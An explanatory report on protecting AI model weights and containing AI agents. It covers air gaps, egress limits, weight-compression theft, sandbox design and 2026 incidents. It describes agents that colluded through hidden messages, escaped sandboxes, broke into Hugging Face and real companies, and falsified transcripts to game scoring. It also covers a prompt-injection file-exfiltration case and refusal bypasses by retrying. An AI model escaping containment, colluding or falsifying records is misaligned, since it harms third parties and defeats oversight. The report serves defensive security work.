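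An air gap removes the easiest way of receiving covert signals, since the receiver can no longer be a program on the internet. But computers also give off sound, heat, light and radio waves, and their power use varies with what they are doing. A spy may learn something by measuring these signs from a machine that no one has tampered with. Malicious software already on a machine can also vary them deliberately to send a message.

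Most of the public evidence for deliberate signalling comes from laboratories. Mordechai Guri's team at Ben-Gurion University had demonstrated a dozen signalling channels in four years, according to *Mind the Gap*. Eran Tromer, a researcher at Columbia University, said in the article that the team had made "a resounding case" that an air gap cannot prevent intentional leaks. But he noted that the team often tested consumer hardware, which is more vulnerable than stripped-down machines built for high security. The demonstrations also start with malicious software already in place, and getting it there is a large part of the attacker's task.

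ESET's survey shows that attackers seen in practice have had an easier option. There is better evidence that intelligence services listen to emissions from machines they haven't tampered with. RAND describes how the CIA studied the sounds of an Egyptian cipher machine and then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. The United States has known about this kind of leak since the Second World War, but the first unclassified paper on it appeared only in 1985.

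Emissions threaten encryption keys more than weights because keys are much smaller. If an attacker could receive 1,000 bits a second from an isolated machine, a 2,000-gigabyte model would take about 500 years to leak, whereas a 256-bit key would take a quarter of a second. The key would be useful only to someone who could also get a copy of the encrypted weights, perhaps from a stolen backup drive. Researchers have used $3,000 of equipment to extract keys from outside the room. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible such attacks are in general.

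### The SL5 Task Force's standard

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published a draft standard meant to close as many of these routes as possible. Security engineers from leading AI companies worked on it with government specialists and data centre operators. It is designed mainly for a developer close to automating AI research, because such a company might earn more by using its best models internally than by selling access to them.

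The standard describes two networks, one inside the other. The outer network has no connection to the internet and supports model development, training and internal use. It may link several sites, including city offices, over encrypted lines. Each line needs two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's product does not expose the traffic.

This network contains weight enclaves, the only places where systems can work directly with the protected weights. Each enclave stays in a single facility and has a physical limit on how much data can leave. It runs only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed, and nobody may program interactively inside it. Experiments written by the company's AI models run outside the enclaves, in confined environments on the outer network.

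The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have soundproof walls, shielding against radio signals and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Staff may not bring in wireless devices, and the rooms contain no cameras or microphones for video calls. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and only people with the highest of five vetting levels may enter without an escort.

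Incoming data goes first to a staging area, where automatic tools check it for attacks such as poisoned training examples. People review anything the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available tools are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The long-distance lines that carry the outer network's encrypted traffic between buildings are also a weak point, and the draft leaves open whether any such line can be secure against a leading state.

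Another open question is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. Governments can consult intelligence records and require people to undergo checks that an employer may not legally perform. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much assurance this provides compared with government approval.

The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, because nobody could add them in six months. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's own page, says that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that, on the default path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

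Governments have also begun to work on standards. The agenda for a workshop held by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, included talks on the SL5 standard and on a standard that RAND was developing for SL3. A company that needs protection from criminals and insiders may therefore get a standard that doesn't require measures meant for a far stronger attacker.

### Data centres for finished models

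A data centre that only runs finished models is easier to isolate than one where researchers train new ones. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes such facilities that would meet SL5. They would divide the system into strictly separate parts, use data diodes, and rely on formally verified rules for exchanging data between parts. Every component would have as few features as possible, which reduces the attack surface and makes proofs easier.

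RAND says that such centres could be built today with proven technology. This is compatible with its 2024 judgement, which was about internet-connected systems made from standard products. The new design has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use.

While the centre's software stays unchanged, a proof about it remains valid and attackers cannot hide malicious code in an update. But any flaw the proof did not cover also remains until someone replaces the software, and the centre cannot quickly adopt a better way of running models.

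The claim that the technology is ready still needs to be tested in practice, since RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping. The task force is less optimistic in its draft and expects the necessary chip features to take years. The two probably differ partly because a centre with fixed software and a few approved uses needs less flexibility than the task force wants for research.

Nevo, the first author on RAND's 2024 report, recommends a similar order of work in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. He argues that no existing facility can both make full use of leading AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. He wants the US government to start with small pilot sites that run models but do not do the initial training. Full-scale facilities would come later and cost tens of billions of dollars. In an emergency, the pilot sites could also hold a model that proved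 after training to be too dangerous to keep anywhere else.

### What isolation costs

The largest drawback of disconnecting a model is that it cannot serve the public. Most AI companies earn money by giving customers access to their models over the internet, and the servers they use for this hold the same weights as any isolated copy. Putting one copy behind an air gap achieves little if a thief can steal another from a connected machine. An air gap is therefore most useful for models that a company keeps to itself, and for new models before their release.

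Even a data centre without public customers normally depends on outside connections. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), explains that these centres collect training data from external storage and may share models with other parties. Many also fetch company documents or live information to answer questions accurately. An isolated model can use only what someone has already brought in. The law firm Wiley, in its summary *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, quotes the draft as recommending "sometimes physical air-gapping" as one layer among several.

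Isolation also slows updates. Staff have to bring in, check and install each one, so isolated machines often run software with published flaws. These flaws are less dangerous than they would be on a connected machine, but they help an attacker who gets a drive inside. ESET warns that an air gap does not stop attackers from "preying on outdated systems or poor employee habits".

Research also suffers, because code has to pass tests and get a signature before a scientist can use it to examine the weights in one of the task force's enclaves. The restriction makes theft harder, since an intruder with the scientist's credentials faces the same delay, but it could turn a five-minute check into a much longer job. The draft therefore leaves the outer network freer so that people can try out new code there.

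Training one model across several sites may become impossible. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates frequently, but the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves, and anything above the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could use drives to exchange updates once a day. If the sites would otherwise exchange them every ten seconds, that would be 8,640 times less often. Developers that need more electricity or chips than one site can provide would have to find a different training method or accept a smaller model.

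### Whether the cost is worth paying

Whether an air gap is worth these drawbacks depends on which of RAND's experts are right. If SL3 measures are sufficient against every attacker, as some believed, an air gap adds little. If no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation, as others believed, an air gap still helps against weaker attackers but fails at its most ambitious purpose. The case for SL5 is strongest if some state operations would defeat SL3 measures but not a well-run disconnected network.

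The experts disagreed most about measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company reduces the number of people who can access them to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND suggests that better interfaces could ease this conflict, because many people can use a model safely if none of them can copy it.

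The public record weakens the more confident claims on both sides. Groups with suspected state links have repeatedly got into networks with no internet connection, so SL3, which permits an internet connection, seems unlikely to stop every state. But every known set of tools for doing this relied on USB drives, which a company can ban and physically block. This is some reason to think strict isolation would hinder even a capable state. The evidence is weaker for the very best operations, which are the least likely to have become public.

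## How far does limiting outgoing data slow a theft?

A company that sells access to a model over the internet cannot put the model behind an air gap, but it can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights (an egress limit). A large model takes up terabytes, while a 750-word answer takes up about five kilobytes, so a connection can carry a great many answers and still be too slow for anyone to copy the weights quickly.

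NIST similarly calls for reducing the capacity of covert channels instead of closing them completely, in a control reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth*.

### The defender's calculation

The time a theft takes depends on three quantities:

*T* = *S* / (*c* × *r*)

Here *S* is the model's size, *c* is the factor by which the thief can compress it, and *r* is the outgoing data rate the thief can use.

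Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and its owner caps outgoing data at one megabyte a second, enough for about 200 answers of 750 words every second, or 17 million a day. Copying the weights would take about 23 days if the thief could use all of that capacity, but then customers would get no answers and someone would surely investigate. If the thief could use only 1% of the capacity unnoticed, the theft would take about six years. Compressing the weights tenfold would cut these times to about two days and eight months.

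A limit only buys time, during which the owner may discover the intruder or newer models may make the stolen one obsolete. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that the defender has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft each day. If *T* is in days, the chance that the thief finishes undetected is

(1 − *p*)^*T*.

They set *p* at 0.1%. At that rate, the six-year theft in the example would succeed about 10% of the time. Compression, by shortening the theft to eight months, would raise its chance of success to about 79%.

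The cap also has to apply to the combined outgoing data of all the machines. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that an attacker who controls 10,000 servers could take a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If the cap of one megabyte a second applied to each server separately, the attacker could send out the full two terabytes in 200 seconds.

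### How much compression helps a thief

Companies commonly compress models two- to fourfold to make them cheaper to run. They can't compress them much further, because the model still has to answer customers quickly and well. A thief can spend time and computing power restoring the model after the theft, so Brown and colleagues tested how much more compression this allows.

Their main test used Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights. They compressed it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, about fourteenfold (they call it sixteenfold), then trained it a little further to recover lost performance. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gets about 25%, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. At about 28-fold compression, it fell to 48.4%.

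The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell much more, from 70.5% to 65.5% at about fivefold compression and to 48.5% at about elevenfold. But this model received only a twentieth as much further training, so a thief who trained it more might do better.

Brown and colleagues also claim that up to 100-fold compression is possible with minimal trade-offs, which goes well beyond what they tested. They base this on a 70-billion-weight model whose numbers stayed close to the originals at 160-fold compression, but they did not check whether it could still answer questions. A thief gains little from a compressed copy that is worse than a freely downloadable model. Even so, a careful defender should assume at least tenfold compression when setting a limit.

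The kind of output a service sends can matter even more than compression. Brown and colleagues imagine an intruder who already controls a server and hides pieces of the weights in answers to fake accounts. The table applies their formula to a 3.6-terabyte model, their rough stand-in for GPT-4. It assumes that the thief has 200,000 fake accounts and can use a tenth of the data in each answer, the highest values they consider.

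| What the average user receives each day | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| The above and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

These times are pessimistic for the defender, since 32-fold compression is more than either tested Qwen model withstood well. The formula also keeps the chance of detection at 0.1% a day however much the thief sends. But the rows differ enough to justify a precaution that Brown and colleagues suggest. A company can produce images, speech and video on separate machines and put the strict limit around the language model, which then only has to send text.

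The researchers also tried three defences that alter the weights. One, training a model to resist compression, made it only 3–10% harder to compress. Another was to rearrange the weights regularly so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. This was also disappointing, because they found an easy way around it for a single layer, though recovering a whole model seemed much harder.

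They considered the third defence, a forensic watermark, the most promising. It hides in the weights a record of where and when that copy was in use. Adding it to a layer takes a tenth of a second, and the record survived further training, but they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A watermark can help trace a theft afterwards but doesn't slow it down.

### Checking that answers are genuine

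Halving the share of outgoing data that a thief can use slows a theft as much as halving the cap, without reducing service to customers. Rinberg and colleagues propose to reduce that share by checking that answers are what the model should have produced. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the computer generates this randomness from a starting number. If the service records that number, a second computer with the same model can repeat the choices. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens, so the answer no longer matches the second computer's.

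Even honest answers do not match exactly, because rounding errors vary from one run to the next. In the experiments, this left more than one possible token at about 2% of positions, where an intruder could still hide data. Rinberg and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much data could get through, instead of testing particular attacks. For a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, the limit was under 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. If a one-terabyte model sent out about a terabyte a day, a limit that low would lengthen a theft from about one day to more than 200.

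The same 0.5% would stretch the hypothetical two-terabyte theft to about 13 years, or 15 months with tenfold compression.

The company could check a random sample of answers instead of every one. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Checking an answer also takes less computation than writing it, because the second computer can process all the tokens at once.

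False alarms could be a problem. Rinberg and colleagues' method scores each token separately, and they give the false alarm rate as under 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. An honest answer of 1,000 tokens would contain about ten false alarms at 1%, while at 0.01% only about one such answer in ten would contain any. The security team would still have to decide how many suspicious tokens from one user or machine justify an investigation.

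The calculated limit also depends on demanding assumptions. The second computer must be free of intruders, and the service must log every answer correctly. The intruder must be unable to influence the random numbers or predict which answers the company will check. The method does not cover physical theft or signals such as the timing of answers. The experiments used 500 ordinary chat prompts, and an attacker might find prompts that leave more room for hidden data. The check detects a leak but prevents it only if the company holds back each answer until it passes, which would slow the service.

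### Limits in practice

RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for hardware that limits outgoing data, such as a low-capacity cable, so that an intruder who controls all the software still cannot raise the limit. RAND gives the example of letting out no more than 5% of the weights' size per year across all connections, but notes that choosing the right figure needs more research. At that rate, copying the weights would take 20 years uncompressed, or two years with tenfold compression.

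Thiergart and colleagues put a similar hardware limit around each weight enclave in their SL5 network. They want it to prevent theft even if nobody notices the attempt. They do not set a figure, because it should depend on the size of the model and the attackers the company expects. To keep the limit low, they recommend doing as much work as possible inside the enclave. For example, the company could remove the model's reasoning and send out only the final answer. The model could also send a general plan for an experiment to less capable models outside, which would carry it out.

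In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had introduced "preliminary" egress limits under its ASL-3 security standard, and described them as experimental. To introduce them, the company had to work out what data was leaving its systems, which made intrusions easier to detect. Its security systems can also block unusually heavy traffic. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal weights before detection, but did not claim that they already were. The standard does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company.

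RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and saw no significant harm to legitimate users. Others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

Much of this disagreement may be about how many people use the model. For a two-terabyte model, 5% of the model per year is about 270 megabytes a day, or 55,000 answers of 750 words. That is plenty for a few hundred researchers, perhaps too little for thousands of AI agents, and far too little for a popular public service. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages, or three terabytes of text a day in total. A limit that allowed this much text would also allow a thief to take most of their 3.6-terabyte model every day.

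Limiting outgoing data is probably an effective way to slow the theft of models that a company keeps for its own staff. There is a strong case that it works less well for popular public services, unless the company can also check what the answers contain.

### What a limit cannot stop

An egress limit slows theft only over the connections it covers. It does not stop an employee from walking out with a drive, or an intruder from copying a forgotten backup from an ordinary server outside the limit.

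Limiting outgoing data also gives little protection to secrets much smaller than the weights. At one megabyte a second, a thief could send out a 100-kilobyte description of a training method in a tenth of a second. A thief who could use only 1% of that rate would need ten seconds.

Limiting outgoing data doesn't stop misuse of the service, because a harmful answer is no larger than a harmless one. It doesn't stop distillation either. At one megabyte a second, the service could send 151 million answers of 750 words in under nine days. The largest distillation campaign against Claude involved that many exchanges.

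Even when the limit works as intended, it delays the theft of a small model much less than that of a large one. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the protected model is much larger than the outputs it needs to send, and they call for other controls when it is not. A thief could copy out a 10-gigabyte model in under three hours at one megabyte a second. At 1% of that rate, the theft would take about 12 days, or little more than one day with tenfold compression. A limit that protects a large model for years may therefore protect a valuable smaller model distilled from it for only a few days.

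## Can a sandbox contain an AI system that is skilled at hacking?

A sandbox limits the harm that software running inside it can do to anything outside, whereas air gaps and egress limits mainly protect a model from outsiders. Sandboxes are older than today's AI. *Application Sandboxing* (Krzyzanowski, 2020) mentions their use for games from unknown developers and for malicious software that researchers want to observe safely. AI companies now also use them for agents, models that can run commands and operate software.

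In 2026 four companies disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. In the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google, someone had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. A sandbox with no route to the internet would probably have prevented all the break-ins, but many useful tasks need some internet access. There is too little public evidence to say whether even a fully disconnected sandbox would contain a model that hacks better than today's.

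### What a sandbox separates

An agent's model usually runs on machines outside the sandbox. It sends commands to the sandbox, often a virtual computer, which carries them out. Whoever sets up the sandbox decides which files it contains, which network addresses it can reach and when to erase it. If the agent runs a command that deletes every file, the command destroys only the files in the sandbox.

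The right amount of separation depends on the job. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three arrangements. In the chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers, where it can do little damage but cannot work on the user's own files. The coding tool runs on the programmer's computer because it needs the programmer's files. At first it asked permission before each risky step, but users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention the more they saw. Anthropic then put a sandbox around the tool, which cut the number of requests by 84%. Most office workers can't judge whether a command is safe, so a third product, for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has shared with it.

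Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Companies that tried the office product found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets them retrieve the machine's logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Exceptions in the boundary

Few sandboxes are completely closed. An agent that writes software often has to download packages, the ready-made components that most programs depend on. Some research tasks require a web browser, and agents that work as a team need somewhere to exchange files. Even the strictest sandbox needs a connection to the model.

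An attacker, or the agent itself, may be able to misuse any of these exceptions, so each one is part of the boundary. Anthropic's office product could connect only to a list of approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outsider reported that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The filter allowed the upload because the address was on the list. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything a program can do there, and changed the filter to accept only requests from the user's own session.

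Anthropic had built the filter itself, and the company says the widely used isolation software underneath it has been dependable. But Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is "not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". Even giving the virtual machine a display added flaws that the model could exploit.

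### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents worked in separate sandboxes that had no direct internet access and were meant to be isolated from each other and from the outside world. But the agents could install packages through an internal service that all the sandboxes shared, and this service downloaded the packages from the internet.

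The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents in the shared service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time an internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
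| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about suspicious network activity; staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents makes the service fail; staff find that it is compromised and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
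| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The sandbox had several layers, and some of them worked. On 9 July two agents broke out of the inner layer, but OpenAI's network controls stopped one of them from connecting to the internet directly. That agent then got out through previously unknown flaws in the shared service, which was allowed to connect to the internet. Agents went on to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and download four private code repositories.

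In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the service, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Most of these agents had tasks they could not solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden text without doing the tasks, but their reasoning shows they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not make that check,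 so the attack could not have improved their scores.

### Why the warnings did not stop it

OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert two weeks before the intrusion, and a team had seen the agents' messages a month before that. The failure was mostly in how people responded. On 27 June the staff on call correctly traced the suspicious activity to the test, but advised no need to stop it. In early July OpenAI repaired the service without realizing that the agents had been using it to cooperate, because the leaders of the response did not know about the messages the other team had seen. The tests then resumed with a new version of the service, and the agents found new flaws in it within about a day.

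Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports a related criticism from Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois. Alabi thinks OpenAI judged the risk only at the start of the test and should have reassessed it each time the agents gained a new ability. The alert on 27 June would have been a natural point to do so, since the agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before. OpenAI may also have had warnings before the tests began. The Stack, a technology news site, cites a Financial Times report that people had warned the company its training approach could lead to a hacking incident.

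Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its AI-assisted monitoring combined several weak signals into one alert. Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, although commercial models refused to help. OpenAI found its agents because they had separately attacked its own network, which set off the alert on 19 July. The next day, investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI might have learned of its role anyway, because Hugging Face's investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package service.

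OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring with hindsight. The June alert also shows that staff may not act on a warning. Under the new rules, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

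Records that an agent can alter are also less reliable than they look. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated to show a different command from the one that ran. The changes were small, and the agents' reasoning suggests they were meant to fool the scoring program rather than people, but they would make the record unreliable for investigators either way.

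### Tests connected by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic, so Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

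In one incident, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one. Claude attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it recognised that the company was real. Anthropic had reached two of the victims by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

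The first review missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found them in August, and they revealed a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the causes. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misconduct by the models. By September it had concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded the malicious package, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts at a simulated version of the incident. Two newer models did so in about 30%. Testers therefore cannot rely on a model to notice that the boundary is missing and stop.

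Meta and Google had similar cases. On 5 August Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems during a test. Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access (quoted in Willison, 2026). It told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full account after investigating. Google's case became public on 18 September. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, during another test by Irregular, by guessing passwords or using publicly available ones. Google said the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. Irregular said the cause was the issue that had affected the other developers, and that it had fixed all known problems.

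The UK AI Security Institute reported a different kind of case on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online after the institute gave it internet access for a test. No sandbox could have prevented this, because the institute gave the model that access deliberately.

### Unknown flaws and unchecked assumptions

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) mainly distinguishes these cases by cause, with configuration errors at Anthropic and Meta and a previously unknown flaw at OpenAI. Configuration errors of this kind are easy to find. Before each test, someone can try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and cancel the test if the attempt succeeds.

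Reading transcripts afterwards is a much worse way to find a break-in. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of them. Only six of the 141,006 runs in its first review led to a break-in, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 96% chance of missing all six.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now wants tests to run without internet access by default, and its outside testers to verify the boundary before every test. It also wants them to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents given impossible tasks tend to look for workarounds. It wants prompts to give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than make claims about the environment that may be false. A live monitor now blocks escape attempts,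 ends the task and alerts a person.

Checking the connection would not have protected OpenAI, because its sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, and OpenAI had deliberately included the package service and tested the arrangement. A defender facing a flaw that nobody knows about needs another barrier behind the first, fewer services that could contain such a flaw, and a constant search for new flaws.

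Several developers had hired Irregular, so one problem there affected them all. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose incidents. A containment standard could easily require a connection check before each test, but it would be much harder to write a rule that protects against unknown flaws.

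### What the incidents leave uncertain

All these models ran without some of the safeguards in customers' versions, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. An ordinary customer's agent is therefore much less likely to behave this way, but stolen and open-weight models can run without these protections.

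The public record also gives a poor idea of how often sandboxes work, because companies announce break-ins but hardly anyone announces that an agent tried to get out and failed. Anthropic's August review of recent tests in its own sandboxes is a partial exception. It found several misconfigurations that models had used, but no case in which a model had broken through the boundary to reach outside systems. This is encouraging, although the review relied on automated monitors, which can miss things.

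Most of what is known about the OpenAI incident comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues had access to more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts and took no payment, but they spent only six days at the company. They concentrated on the week of the attack and did not assess OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted. Before this review, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI.

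### Stronger sandboxes

OpenAI's main lesson was that security controls must be independent of each other. It now requires risky code to run in virtual machines behind two separate network barriers, one around the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. The events of 9 July support this lesson, because after the inner layer failed, the network controls held until the agents found a route that both layers left open. Independence is hard to achieve. OpenAI had several controls before the incident, but they all allowed traffic through the same service, and many sandboxes used the same credential for it.

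OpenAI also decided to block outgoing traffic by default. It first blocked all such traffic from this environment and removed the package service. Under the new design, the riskiest work has no internet access, direct or indirect, except through a restricted service that keeps copies of web pages. Other research may use that service to fetch live pages if OpenAI approves. This exception needs close attention because agents used a similar service in May to put files on an outside website.

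Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the original exception, which gave the agents access to the package service, was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI says that some work in the environment needed package downloads. But because the set of 898 tasks was fixed, OpenAI could probably have installed the required packages in advance. This would have taken more preparation, and an agent that unexpectedly needed another package would have had to work without it.

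The third change is to test the boundary continuously, using AI models as the attackers. This should catch gaps that open when staff change a setting or add a service. The tester can also be as skilled as the agent the sandbox has to hold. Before its partners test a model, Anthropic asks them to have that model look for a way out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. But no number of failed attempts can prove that there is no way out. OpenAI's agents succeeded partly because there were many of them and they shared what they learned, so a short trial with a single agent would be a weak test.

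Better sandboxes will help less with agents that people use in daily life, because those agents need access to real accounts. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, notes that a sandbox controls what an agent can reach but not what it may do there. In its example, the permissions of an agent handling gym reservations specified which service it could call but not whose reservations it could change. Agents can also influence each other from separate sandboxes, as OpenAI's did through a shared store of packages. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, warns that personal agents could do the same through email or shared documents. An agent could then pass harmful instructions to another without leaving its sandbox.

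## What does withholding a model from release achieve?

A sandbox can contain an agent during a test, but it does not stop a person from deliberately misusing a model. A developer can make misuse harder by restricting who may use the model and for what.

Withholding a model mainly gives defenders time. In most tests in 2026, freely downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading models in hacking ability, and rival companies can catch up sooner. The delay is valuable if defenders repair their software before it ends. But restrictions also keep the best tools from many of the people who have to make those repairs.

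### Forms of withholding

Few developers keep a finished model entirely to themselves. Most choose one or more of the milder arrangements in the table.

| Arrangement | Harm it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Misuse by outsiders; distillation | Theft of the weights; accidents inside the company |
| Release to chosen partners | Misuse by the general public | Leaks through partners and their suppliers |
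| Release of results only | Misuse by customers, who cannot instruct the model directly | Misuse of the results, such as details of an unrepaired flaw |
| Release with some abilities blocked | Misuse in the blocked subjects | Requests that get past the filters |
| Release of the service but not the weights | Removal of safeguards; use that nobody can monitor or stop | Misuse the developer fails to notice; distillation |

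Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) gives an example of releasing only a model's results. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask the model to write an attack.

Keeping a model's weights private is so common that it is easy to overlook as a restriction. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that publishes the weights permanently loses the ability to monitor how people use the model, ban users, strengthen the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model. The safeguards that remain may be weak. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

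### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

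Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. The plan was for them to find and fix the worst flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model, as Mozilla did with Firefox. Some had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

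Opinions differed on whether the danger was real. The independent developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing". Both companies had a commercial interest, so AISI's tests are better evidence. In those tests, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began testing in 2023. The danger was therefore more than marketing, but Anthropic was not the only company with such a model.

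The restriction failed almost immediately. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat group reached the model on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. The group was still using it two weeks later, when Bloomberg published its story, though not for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems.

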